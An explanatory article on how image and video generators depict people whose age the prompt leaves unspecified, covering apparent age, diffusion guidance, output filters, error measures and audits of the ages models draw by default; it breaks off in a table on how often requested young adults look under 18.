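# How image and video generators handle people of unspecified or ambiguous age

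## Why age is hard to pin down in a generated image

Image and video generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. Many prompts are underspecified, which here means that they ask for a person without giving an age. "A photo of a student" fits a child of eight, a teenager and a doctoral candidate of forty, but the generator will still produce a person who looks a certain age. This matters mainly for protecting children. Companies that run generators allow ordinary pictures of minors and forbid sexual ones, so they need a way to tell whether a picture shows a minor, and often they have only the person's looks to go on.

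### Chronological, requested and apparent age

A living person has a chronological age, the time since birth. Researchers who assemble collections of photographs want to record it, and *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) describes how they go about it: they ask the person, infer the age from other sources, or guess from appearance. Asking and inferring both depend on a birth that really took place. A synthetic person never had one, so only the guess remains. (An edited photograph of a real person is a different case, since the person in it does have a birth date.)

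A synthetic person has a requested age if the prompt states one. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025), for example, used 12,960 portrait prompts, each with an exact age between 10 and 78. Apparent age is the age that a viewer or a program would assign from appearance alone, and it may not match the requested age. If the prompt states no age, a model that runs it many times will produce a spread of apparent ages, which is the model's default age for that prompt.

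People disagree about how old a face looks. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) used 7,591 photographs of real people and defined the apparent age in each as the average of about 38 viewers' guesses. The researchers' models estimated that viewers' guesses typically had a standard deviation of 4.2 years, and this figure barely changed when the models were trained on more photographs. If guesses follow a bell curve with that spread, nearly a third of viewers would guess that a face with an apparent age of 20 is under 18. The true share may be lower, because 4.2 years is an average over all ages and viewers seem to agree more about young adults. Foitos and colleagues also cite a known bias: people underestimate the ages of the old and overestimate those of the young, which makes minors harder to identify.

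Apparent age also depends on how much of the person the viewer can see. For *You Only Learn One Query* (2023), thirty trained annotators in separate groups judged the ages of people in 500 images, some from cropped faces and some from the whole body. They agreed more when they saw the body. A program that reads only faces may therefore estimate a different age than a person who sees the full picture. Researchers still use apparent age widely, partly because human annotators can supply it easily, as *Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (2025) points out.

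### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the clean picture from the noisy one. Sander Dieleman, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, explains this process in his talk *Building Image and Video Generators from Latents to Control* (AI Engineer, 2026). Most systems apply it to a compressed version of the picture, a small grid of numbers instead of the full set of pixels, as his essay *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes.

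To make a new picture, the program starts with a grid of pure noise, and the network predicts the clean picture that might lie underneath. Many pictures could fit the noise, so the prediction is blurry. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the network more formally as pointing towards the average of all the clean images that fit both the noise and the prompt. The program takes a small step in that direction and runs the network again. With slightly less noise, fewer clean pictures fit, so their average is sharper. After perhaps fifty steps, only one picture is left, and a decoder expands it into pixels. Broad shapes settle before fine detail, so a student's height and build are presumably in place before the texture of the skin.

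No step in this procedure sets age separately. The word "student" narrows the possible images to those that fit it, and random noise determines which one is generated. The same prompt with different noise can produce a student who looks ten years older.

One refinement probably narrows the range. At each step the program makes two predictions, *u* without the prompt and *c* with it, and then exaggerates the difference:

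guided prediction = *u* + *s*(*c* − *u*)

Here *s* is a number that the operator chooses. At *s* = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt, and larger values push the result beyond it. This technique, called guidance, makes individual pictures better but also more alike, and according to Dieleman practically everyone leaves it on. If most of the students in the training pictures look about twenty, strong guidance should produce a smaller share of eight-year-olds than the training pictures contain. This is an inference from how guidance works, and only a count of actual outputs can confirm it.

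A person in a generated video should also stay the same person, and so the same age, throughout the clip. Most video generators remove noise from all the frames together, though some work frame by frame. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the risks and safeguards of the company's first public video generator, credits processing many frames at once with keeping a subject the same even after it temporarily leaves the picture.

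Age estimates can vary even when a face barely moves, however. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using 1,688 frames from a 60-second video of one of their own team. The estimates varied considerably from frame to frame even while he sat nearly still, and more so when he talked, smiled or frowned. Unlike him, a synthetic person in a similar clip has no chronological age to compare the estimates with, so whoever checks the clip must choose whether to use the average estimate, the youngest one or some other rule.

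### Four places to control age

An image model learns what a word like "student" looks like from the pictures its developer chose for training. If those captioned "student" mostly show university campuses, the model will mostly draw adults. Developers can discard pictures, change the balance between groups or rewrite captions. For Sora, OpenAI removed the most explicit and violent material before training and generated detailed new captions for the rest. Child filtering goes further by removing all images of minors, with the aim of making the model unable to draw a schoolchild whatever the prompt.

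Developers can change a model after its first round of training. Dieleman describes that first round as learning the whole range of images, and later tuning as picking the "sliver" of that range that the developer wants. Tuning could make most generated students adults without removing any pictures of children from the original data. It can also add a control that the model lacked. *Diffusion Templates* (2026) describes an add-on trained on labelled portraits from IMDB-WIKI, a collection made up mainly of celebrities between 20 and 40. The researchers first evened out the age groups. The add-on accepts a number from 10 to 90, and the face in the portrait ages as the number rises. Concept erasure removes an ability by altering a model's weights so that the model no longer renders a chosen concept.

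The user's prompt can supply a requested age, as in "a 22-year-old university student", but vaguer wording leaves the age less certain. In a video-editing experiment in *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025), the feedback on a poor result was that the description "A woman is young" was too vague and should give an explicit age range, such as 20 to 25. The system may also influence the age. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that develops a basic prompt into a worked-out image, and a system of this kind may set the student's age before it starts drawing.

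The last check is an output filter, which examines the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes software that checks the request, then any text and images that go into the generator, and finally the picture that comes out. The student picture would pass every check, whatever age the student appears to be, because nothing in it breaks a rule.

Some products offer a setting that cuts across this scheme. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* gives developers who use Imagen, a Google image model, a choice between people of all ages, adults only, and no people at all. For Imagen 4 the default includes minors. Google Cloud has the same options in its more general image interface. With the adults-only option, "a photo of a student" should return an adult even though the prompt gives no age. Firebase's *ImagenPersonFilterLevel*,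 a page from Google's platform for app developers, describes this option as filtering out images of children, which suggests a check on the output. (The same page marks all Imagen models for shutdown, from June 2026 at the earliest, in favour of Google's Gemini image models.)

Training data, tuning and prompts affect how likely a generator is to depict a person of a particular age. Only the output filter checks the finished image, and a company can enforce that filter only where it runs the generator itself. Anyone can download and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer has to rely much more on the data and tuning.

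### Why the boundary at 18 matters

Most images of minors are ordinary and wanted, such as family scenes, picture book illustrations, and images for school brochures or clothing advertisements. Sexual images of minors are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that also covers AI-generated material, although legal definitions of a depicted child differ between countries. A generator that could not draw children would be safer in this respect, but it would be useless for much legitimate work.

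Deciding how old a person looks is separate from deciding what the picture shows. Age changes the outcome only for content that a company allows when it depicts adults but not when it depicts minors. A picture of a student reading at a desk, for example, is acceptable whether the student is fourteen or twenty.

OpenAI's rules for the first Sora treated minors differently in text requests and uploaded photographs. If its software found that a text request referred to someone under 18, the request could go ahead, but under much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. If the software found a minor in a photograph that a user had uploaded to animate, OpenAI refused the request. Mistaking an adult student for a minor would therefore usually make no difference to a text request for a harmless video, but it would block a request to animate the student's photograph. OpenAI's *Sora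 2 System Card* again lists stringent moderation thresholds for content involving minors.

The cutoff at 18 is exact, but apparent age is imprecise, and few viewers can reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old by sight. A common response is an age buffer, a threshold set above 18 to allow for errors. With a buffer at 25, a system treats anyone who looks younger than 25 as a possible minor, including many adults.

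### How to count the mistakes

Software for judging age is either an age estimator, which outputs a number of years, or an under-18 classifier, which outputs only whether the person looks like a minor. For synthetic people, the answer used to score both is either someone's judgement or the requested age.

The following counts are invented. A filter examines 1,000 images, of which 100 depict minors.

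| | Filter flags a minor | Filter finds no minor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image depicts a minor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Image depicts an adult | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of depicted minors that the filter flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%, the minors it mistakes for adults. The false alarm rate is the share of adults that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that depict minors, 90 out of 135, or about 67%.

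A filter's precision, the share of flagged images that actually depict minors, depends heavily on how common minors are in the images. Suppose a filter catches 90% of images of minors and wrongly flags 5% of images of adults. If it examines 10,000 images and only 100 depict minors, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 495, so its precision is about 15%. With the same error rates, its precision would be higher if more of the images depicted minors. Precision measured on a test set with many children is therefore a poor guide to precision on a service where children are rare.

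The usual measure of an age estimator's accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of its mistakes in years, regardless of direction. If an estimator gives 19 for a person of 16, 17 for a person of 19 and 31 for a person of 30, the errors are 3, 2 and 1 years and the MAE is 2. The first error misclassifies a minor as an adult, the second misclassifies an adult as a minor, and the third is harmless. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that MAE is the wrong measure for checks against an age limit because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

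The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in two neighbouring fields. In NIST's tests of age checks, a positive result means that the person looks old enough, so a false positive is an under-age person whom the software lets through. OpenAI uses the term for adults and cartoon children whom Sora's filter flagged by mistake. A low false positive rate is therefore a sign of better child protection in NIST's tables, but of less inconvenience to users in OpenAI's figures.

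### The age of the user and the age of the person in the picture

The two fields also deal with different people. An age check on a user is meant to establish the chronological age of a real person. NIST says such software could be used to control alcohol sales or access to mature content online. Some systems estimate age without analyzing a face. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age, hours of use and the user's stated age. It applies the safer settings when the estimate is uncertain, and an adult misclassified as under 18 can correct the mistake with a selfie through an identity-checking service.

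Nobody can correct a mistake about a synthetic student's age by checking documents or a real face, because the student exists only in the picture. The user's age doesn't establish the age of the person in the image either. OpenAI restricted the first Sora to users aged 18 or over and still ran an under-18 classifier on the people in their requests.

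## What models draw when the prompt gives no age

In most audits, models draw young adults, but some prompts, and at least one model, often produce people who look younger. The measured default age depends on what else the prompt mentions, the number of pictures, and who or what judges the ages.

### Early audits

In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), Microsoft researchers Naik and Nushi requested pictures of a "person" from DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image generator, and from the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. They kept the first 50 images from each model that showed a human. Three crowd workers sorted each person into one of four age groups (child or minor, 18–40, 40–60, over 60), and the researchers used the majority's choice. DALL-E 2 drew an adult aged 18–40 in 76% of its images, while the people Stable Diffusion drew varied more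 in age.

Fifty images are enough to show a strong tendency, but the sampling error on that 76% is about 12 percentage points either way. Small samples are even less useful for measuring how often a model draws minors. If none of 50 images shows a minor, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. A tester would need about 300 images without a minor to bring that limit down to 1%.

Naik and Nushi also tested occupations, again with 50 images for each, and the apparent ages varied by job. At least 96% of DALL-E 2's nurses, receptionists and electricians looked 18 to 40, but at least 78% of its truck drivers and chief executives looked 40 to 60. Stable Diffusion drew bartenders and programmers almost entirely as young adults, and many of its bus drivers looked over 60. Personality words also affected apparent age. In DALL-E 2's images, people described as caring more often looked over 60, and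 those described as lazy or ambitious looked 18 to 40.

Images of everyday activities skewed even younger in a small Italian study. In *Designed to exclude?*, De Ninno, Melis and Belotti (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, which at the time used DALL-E 3 to make pictures, for realistic images of 36 activities, such as mopping the floor or waiting for the bus. They ran each prompt in three separate conversations and did the classification themselves. Of 156 people in 108 images, 140 looked young. Only two older women appeared, both in groups, and most of the "older" men looked no more than fifty or so. The choice of activities probably contributed, because the researchers deliberately included technologies in the prompts, from cryptocurrency to robot vacuum cleaners. Their "young" group also doesn't separate minors from adults.

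In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) covered a much wider range of topics, 160 in all, including occupations, emotions, family life and actions. They generated about 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, and collected 8,000 from Google's image search for comparison. Human labellers sorted the people into young, adult and senior. "Young" here means children up to early adolescence, and older teenagers count as adults. Results for some of the prompt groups follow, in rounded percentages.

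| Prompt group | Stable Diffusion 1.5: young / adult / senior | Flux-1: young / adult / senior |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-income roles | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 48 / 52 |
| Low-income roles | 0 / 78 / 22 | 0 / 66 / 34 |
| Positive actions, such as studying | 21 / 77 / 2 | 10 / 88 / 3 |
| Negative actions, such as fighting | 8 / 82 / 11 | 3 / 80 / 17 |
| Positive emotions | 7 / 78 / 15 | 5 / 85 / 10 |
| Negative emotions | 1 / 87 / 12 | 30 / 55 / 15 |

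Both models almost never draw children when the prompt gives a job title, but they sometimes do when it describes an action or a feeling. Children also appeared in about a fifth of Stable Diffusion's results for family descriptions. A company therefore cannot assume that a prompt without an age will produce an adult. These shares also understate the number of minors because older teenagers are counted as adults. The 30% for Flux-1 is uncertain because all of that model's percentages for emotions are multiples of five, which suggests that the labellers judged few of those images.

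### Recent models and larger samples

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of faces generated from a plain request. It tested eight openly available models released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model generated 1,000 usable faces from a prompt for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person. FairFace, a widely used program, sorted the faces into age bands.

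In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. Children, teenagers, middle-aged people and especially old people were underrepresented compared with the world's population. The share of faces under 40 ranged from 78.5% to 100% and averaged 92%, compared with 62.7% of people worldwide. This comparison understates the skew toward young adults, because the world's under-40s include children, while the models' under-40s are nearly all adults. Western and Chinese models were similarly skewed.

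SANA 1.5 was the exception, with FairFace labelling more than 60% of its faces as white girls or young women aged 10 to 19. The averages that Wei and colleagues report imply that about 12% of all the portraits were labelled under 20, and that SANA produced well over half of those. Some of these faces may have looked 18 or older, since the band includes ages 18 and 19 and FairFace often confuses neighbouring bands. FairFace assigned the right band to 86% of faces in a collection of photographs of adults, but did worse on two collections that include children and adolescents. Even so, SANA shows that a model's default age can be close to the legal boundary when the prompt gives no hint of youth.

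Commercial models gave similar results in Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which is mainly about gender and skin tone but also measures age. Balestri used four prompts that mean almost the same thing ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone"), each with the word "photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 each made 400 images per prompt, 3,200 in total. DeepFace, an open-source library, estimated a mean age of 26.5 years for Gemini's images and 31.7 for GPT's, and neither children nor old people appeared often.

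Balestri reports a *t*-statistic of 42.35 for the 5.2-year difference between the models' mean ages. With 1,600 images per model, this implies that the estimated ages within a model had a standard deviation of only about 3.5 years. By comparison, viewers' guesses about a single photograph typically varied by 4.2 years in the study of apparent age described earlier. Some of the narrowness may come from DeepFace, since an age estimator can understate the differences between faces.

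Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, looked at whether a change of scene loosens the default. They combined 92 occupations with related places, unrelated places or no place at all, and generated 66,240 images with four models. A language model that can read images, GPT-5-mini, labelled 30 attributes in each image. For every attribute the researchers calculated how strongly the labels cluster:

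concentration = 1 − *H* / log *K*

*K* is the number of possible labels, and *H* is the entropy of the results, which measures how evenly they are spread across the labels. The score is 0 if every label is equally common and 1 if all images get the same label. Age range scored 0.978, the highest of the 30 attributes. With five age labels, for example, a score of 0.978 would mean that over 99% of images had the same label.

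This seems to contradict the earlier finding that chief executives look older than nurses, but the age labels may be too broad to show that difference. One prompt that Kolli and colleagues used to check their method included the phrase "an adult waitress", so a single label may cover most of working life. If so, the score mainly shows that people with occupations look like adults. The age labels hardly varied across the whole set, even though the unrelated places included a playground and a school hallway.

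### Video models

Audits of video models have focused on attributes other than age, and none of the three papers described here gives a default age. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) examined OpenAI's Sora for gender stereotypes and described bias in video generators as unexplored. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) measured associations with race and gender in videos of 17 occupations and 7 awards. *VABench* (2025), a test of audio and video quality, informally observes that Google's Veo 3 mostly draws people who look white and that Seedance, from an Asian developer, mostly draws people who look Asian.

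The closest evidence on video comes from still images. Wan2.1, one of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, is primarily a video generator, and 98.1% of its portraits looked under 40. Whether its clips have the same skew is unknown, especially since prompts for clips usually describe an action, and actions changed the age mix in still images.

### Where the missing age comes from

Over many runs, the ages a diffusion model draws should roughly match the ages in training pictures with similar captions. Any word in the prompt can therefore affect the age drawn, even if the prompt doesn't state an age.

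The clearest demonstration comes from Wei and colleagues, who added one of six emotion words to their portrait prompt and changed nothing else. With "angry", the share of faces aged 20–39 fell from 80.3% to 40.4%, and the share aged 40–59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%. "Happy" changed the people drawn the least. They attribute these effects to how often emotion words and kinds of people occur together in captioned pictures, and they cite research that predicted a substantial part of diffusion models' bias from such pairings. The evidence for this explanation is less direct for the Chinese models, because nobody has publicly examined their training data in comparable depth.

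The gender a model draws may also affect the age it draws. In Balestri's results, the average age of the people GPT drew rose with the share of men across the four prompts. "A human being" gave 99% men and a mean age of 33.7, while "someone" gave 28% men and a mean age of 29.0. In Gemini, the prompts with more men had lower average ages. Four prompts are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that a link between gender and age in one model may not hold in another.

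De Ninno and colleagues asked the chatbot about its choices. It had drawn a man listening to a match on the radio, and it put his age at about 48, linking this to people who had known the golden age of radio. This fits the idea that context supplies the age, but a chatbot's explanation is not a record of how the picture was made. It described another man as 58, though he looked to be in his thirties or forties.

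The plain word "person" gives no context, so the ages models draw for it need a further explanation, which may partly lie in how people write captions. Balestri cites work which found that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, applies "person" more readily to white and male faces and tends to label others by race or gender. Something similar may happen with age. People probably caption a picture of an eight-year-old "boy" or "girl", and may well use "elderly" for an eighty-year-old. The pictures captioned only "person" would then show mostly adults of unremarkable age. None of the audits tested whether this happens with age.

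### How guidance narrows the spread

Guidance, the technique that exaggerates the difference a prompt makes, should narrow the spread further. In an idealised form, its effect on the share of each age group is:

guided share ∝ *p*₀ × (*p*₁ / *p*₀)^*s*

Here *p*₀ is the group's share among all training pictures of people, *p*₁ is its share among pictures that fit the prompt, and *s* is the guidance strength. The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. At *s* = 1, the formula reproduces the age mix of the training pictures that fit the prompt. Real systems only approximate the formula, which treats all pictures within an age group alike.

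In an invented example, 45% of the adults in the training pictures are aged 20–39, 35% are 40–59 and 20% are 60 or over. Among those captioned "bartender", the shares are 70%, 25% and 5%. With *s* = 3, the youngest group has a weight of 45 × (70/45)³, or about 169. The middle group has 35 × (25/35)³, about 13, and the oldest has 20 × (5/20)³, about 0.3. After rescaling the weights to total 100%, 93% of the generated bartenders are aged 20–39. The table adds the same calculation for "chief executive", also with invented training shares.

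| Age group | All pictures of adults | "Bartender" in training | "Bartender" with *s* = 3 | "Chief executive" in training | "Chief executive" with *s* = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20–39 | 45% | 70% | 93% | 35% | 16% |
| 40–59 | 35% | 25% | 7% | 50% | 78% |
| 60 and over | 20% | 5% | under 1% | 15% | 6% |

Both defaults cover a much narrower range of ages than the training pictures, and they centre on different ages. Naik and Nushi found this kind of split between young bartenders and middle-aged chief executives in Stable Diffusion, but their experiment does not show how much of it came from guidance.

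Guidance strengthens whatever sets the prompt apart from the average picture. The word "person" barely distinguishes between age groups, so for a plain portrait the ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀ should be close to 1 for every group, and guidance should change little. The concentration on ages 20–39 in plain portraits therefore probably has other causes, such as the choice of training pictures, the captions or later tuning.

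### Other possible influences

Developers often tune a model to produce results that people like better. If people find young faces more attractive, this tuning could lower the default age. Wei and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They rated their generated faces with software trained on human judgements of attractiveness. Under the plain prompt, the software gave low ratings to 2.4% of faces under 40 and 18.1% of middle-aged faces, so tuning that rewarded high ratings would tend to favour young faces. However, the software makes more mistakes with middle-aged faces. A proper test would compare the same model before and after tuning, which none of these audits did.

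Some systems also change the prompt before the image model receives it. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, observed OpenAI altering prompts behind the scenes and suggested this as a reason why DALL-E drew more women than men. The same technique could add an age, such as by changing "a teacher" to "a teacher in her forties". The age would then look to the user like the image model's default, even though it came from the added text.

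A system can influence the result without writing a new prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compares models that process the prompt with a large language model and finds the highest bias scores in two of them, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5. More complex prompts raised the scores further. SANA's software adds a standing instruction to every user's prompt, which could conceivably explain its unusually young faces. The language model alone is unlikely to be the cause, because Qwen-Image also uses one and had the second-lowest share of faces under 40 in the portrait audit.

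Online pictures of people already skew young. Balestri cites a 2024 study of image search in which general queries about people returned mostly younger age groups. A model trained on such pictures would draw mostly younger people even if it reproduced their mix of ages faithfully. To show that a model exaggerates the skew, a researcher would need to compare its outputs with its training pictures, which outsiders cannot see for most commercial models. Porikli and Porikli compared generated images with Google images for the same prompts, but they looked at race, places and gender, not age.

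### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes tests on underspecified prompts. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI measured gender, race and skin tone for GPT-4o's built-in image generator and for DALL-E 3, but did not report age.

OpenAI's tests used three measures. The first is the overall share of each class. Among individuals, 79% of the people GPT-4o generated were male, compared with 86% for DALL-E 3. The second is entropy, which ranges from 0, when everyone belongs to one class, to 1, when all classes are equally common. For gender, it rose from 0.17 with DALL-E 3 to 0.27 with GPT-4o. The third is the share of prompts that produced at least one person outside the most common class in 20 runs. For the gender of individuals, it rose from 35% to 46%.

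The last measure would suit age well, because child protection depends on rare results as much as on the average. If a model draws an apparent minor in 5% of its pictures for a prompt, the probability that a batch of 20 includes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At a rate of 1%, the probability is 18%. The same document describes a classifier that separates photorealistic children from photorealistic adults in uploaded images, so OpenAI already had a tool for a crude count.

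### Disagreement over the right default

Measuring a skew does not settle what the default should be. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias audits, treats a report of disparities as a measurement that sets neither an ideal nor a pass mark. It also distinguishes representation bias, where a model favours some groups over others, from amplification bias, where it departs from the proportions in its training data, and the two need different standards of comparison. A model that exactly reproduced the proportions in a training set of mostly young people would show representation bias but not amplification bias.

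One way to judge the ages a model draws is to compare them with the real population. Wei and colleagues did this with United Nations figures for the world, then with figures for the United States, Europe and China. In both comparisons, the models drew too many young adults and too few old people. Naik and Nushi compared the gender and race of people drawn in various occupations with US labour statistics, but they warned that matching those figures would not make a model fair, because the real distribution is itself biased.

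If a generator matched the population when the prompt says only "person", it would draw many children whom nobody asked for, and an output filter would mistake more minors for adults. A filter that misses 10% of depicted minors would make 30 such mistakes in 1,000 pictures of one person each if 30% of them showed minors, but only one if 1% did. These mistakes matter only for content that a company allows if everyone shown is an adult.

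Others aim for variety. OpenAI wants its model to fill in missing details with a range of possibilities that suits the context, and does not treat any one balance as correct. *FairImagen* (2025), a method for making generated people more diverse, varies age across three groups of roughly 18–30, 31–55 and 56 or over. None of these groups includes children, so a model could do well on a test that uses them without ever drawing a child.

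The remaining option is to draw adults unless the prompt says otherwise. Google's adults-only setting for developers is meant to be a stricter version of this. Child filtering also raises the default age, and tuning can shift the ages drawn towards a chosen spread. An adult default produces fewer unrequested minors and has little downside for prompts like "a person" or "a doctor". It works less well for a family at breakfast or a pupil at a desk, where people would naturally expect a child even though the prompt gives no age.

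An adult default also doesn't settle how old the adults should look. If the estimated ages in Balestri's study follow a bell curve with the spread calculated above, about a third of Gemini's default people would look younger than 25, compared with about 3% of GPT's. A filter that flags anyone who looks younger than 25 would flag all of these people. A default near 30 would avoid most of those false alarms, but it would make adults in their early twenties rarer in pictures where they belong.

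## Two experiments on whether models draw the age they are asked for

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that stating an age in the prompt narrows the range of ages a generated person might appear to be, but does not fix the apparent age. One compared the ages requested for tens of thousands of portraits with estimates from two computer programs. In the other, people judged the ages of girls in a smaller set of generated images, and in some models a girl's apparent age depended on her race.

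### A test with 12,960 prompts

For *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Alexey Novikov and three colleagues wrote prompts for realistic selfies, each specifying an age, a nationality and a sex. The prompts covered 212 nationalities and 30 ages between 10 and 78, with 432 prompts for each age. Half the prompts were for males and half for females. The researchers ran the full set on three openly available models: FLUX.1-dev (Flux), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and Epic Realism, a community-made version of the older Stable Diffusion XL.

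The researchers then ran the pictures through two age estimators. MiVOLO-D1 is public and has done well in public tests. JAM is a proprietary program that three of the four researchers helped develop. The researchers treated the requested age as the correct answer. They calculated the mean absolute error (MAE), in years, and the correlation between the requested and estimated ages, which is 1 if the estimates rise in a perfect straight line with the requested ages.

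| Generator | MAE, MiVOLO-D1 | MAE, JAM | Correlation, MiVOLO-D1 | Correlation, JAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Epic Realism | 2.99 | 3.52 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 0.975 | 0.986 |
| Flux | 5.26 | 4.68 | 0.959 | 0.965 |

The high correlations cover an age range of nearly 70 years, so a model can score above 0.95 by drawing children, middle-aged people and old people correctly, even if it doesn't clearly distinguish 17 from 21.

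The correlation between requested and estimated age is much weaker within a single decade. In JAM's estimates for Flux, it was 0.38 for requested ages 20–29 and 0.20 for 30–39. Some of this drop is expected, because ages within one decade have a standard deviation of only about 3 years, while the root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes) was 5.9 years for this pairing. Random errors of that size would give a correlation of about 3 / √(3² + 5.9²), or 0.45. The result for people in their twenties is close to that, and the result for people in their thirties is further below it. With this much scatter, if Flux were asked for one person aged 22 and another aged 28, JAM would estimate the "22-year-old" to be older nearly a quarter of the time.

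The other models distinguished neighbouring ages more clearly. Epic Realism's correlations stayed between 0.70 and 0.78 from the teens to the forties, although it missed requested ages of 70–79 by 7.7 years on average. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came closest for ages 10–19, with an MAE of 1.92 years. Flux's MAE for the same ages was 4.80, but its correlation was 0.83. A large error with a high correlation suggests that the mistakes follow a pattern, such as consistently drawing people too old or too young.

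Novikov and colleagues also counted pictures whose estimated age was more than 11 years from the age requested. By JAM's estimates, 2–3% of the pictures from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 looked more than 11 years too young, and another 3–5% looked more than 11 years too old. MiVOLO-D1's estimates put far more pictures outside the 11-year limit, including more than 8–10% of Flux's faces.

In both models, women and girls came out younger than men and boys of the same requested age. JAM's estimates for Flux were 2.18 years above the requested age for males and 0.66 years above for females. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they were 0.26 years below for males and 1.10 years below for females.

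JAM's estimates for Epic Realism also varied by region. They averaged 1.95 years below the requested age for African nationalities and 2.62 years below it for Asian ones, and were often above it for North American ones. If the Asian figure also holds for young adults, estimates for a requested 20-year-old would average 17.4.

### Generator error and estimator error

All these figures share a flaw. The difference between the estimated and the requested age has two parts:

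estimated − requested = (apparent − requested) + (estimated − apparent)

The first part is the generator's error, and the second is the estimator's. Novikov and colleagues measured only their sum. Here are four invented pictures, all with a requested age of 20.

| Apparent age | Estimated age | Generator's error | Estimator's error | Recorded error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 24 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
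| 20 | 24 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 17 | 24 | −3 | +7 | +4 |
| 16 | 20 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

The first three pictures get the same score, although the third shows an apparent minor and the first two do not. The fourth also shows an apparent minor, and it would count as a perfect result in the study.

Flux is the least accurate model according to both estimators, which makes that finding somewhat more secure. Both were applied to the same pictures, so the gap between 5.26 and 4.68 years for Flux must come from the estimators. Their results also differ for the other two models. Epic Realism is 0.9 years more accurate than Stable Diffusion 3.5 according to MiVOLO-D1, but the two are almost level according to JAM.

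The same data could be used to separate the generator's error from the estimators' own errors. If the two estimators' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the generator's, any correlation between their recorded errors must come from the pictures, and the covariance of the recorded errors equals the variance of the generator's error. Suppose, for illustration, that the recorded errors for Flux average zero and have a correlation of 0.5. The two estimators' root mean square errors are 6.73 and 5.92 years, so the covariance would be 0.5 × 6.73 × 5.92, or about 19.9. The generator's error would then have a standard deviation of √19.9, or about 4.5 years, and the estimators' own errors would have standard deviations of about 5.0 and 3.9 years. The paper reports each estimator's results separately and does not give the correlation between their errors.

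This calculation fails if the estimators share a weakness. For example, both might underestimate the age of synthetic faces because of their smooth skin, and their agreement would then make the generator look worse than it is. According to the paper's ethics statement, the researchers used real users' data only from people over 18. If that also applies to JAM's training, its estimates for pictures of children deserve extra caution.

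Human ratings would separate the two errors directly, because apparent age is by definition the age viewers see, but they require enough viewers. Foitos and colleagues estimated a spread of 4.2 years in guesses for a single photograph. With that spread, the average of 38 guesses has a random error of about 0.7 years, compared with about 1.7 years for the average of six.

Human raters also tend to overestimate young people's ages. In Bridgewater and Yates (2025), *Adults’ perceptions of children’s age*, 400 college students gave 15,702 age ratings to headshots of 245 children followed from age 4 to 12. The students guessed nearly two years too high at age 4 and about eight months too high at age 12. *Differences between perceived age and chronological age in women* reports that assessors from all five ethnic groups in the study overestimated the ages of younger women, with the largest gap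 for women aged 20–34. A generated person who looks 18 to the average viewer may therefore resemble real people who are somewhat younger.

Perceived age also depends on the viewer. In *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance*, assessors gave Chinese women's faces the lowest ages and French women's the highest, about five years apart on average. French assessors gave the lowest estimates and South African assessors the highest. Some of the regional gaps in the generated portraits may therefore reflect how people and programs judge age from faces. But Novikov and colleagues say the gaps are larger for synthetic faces than for real ones judged by the same estimator, so the generators probably contribute.

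### The figure a filter designer needs

Someone designing an output filter needs to know how often a person requested as a young adult looks under 18. Novikov and colleagues do not report this, and it cannot be calculated from an average error alone. The next table assumes that errors follow a bell curve, with the root mean square error that JAM gave for Flux (5.92 years) in every row, and only the average shift varies.

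| Average shift | Estimated under 18 when the requested age is 20 | Estimated under 18 when the requested age is 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 years too old | 16% | 3% |
| None | 37% | 12% |
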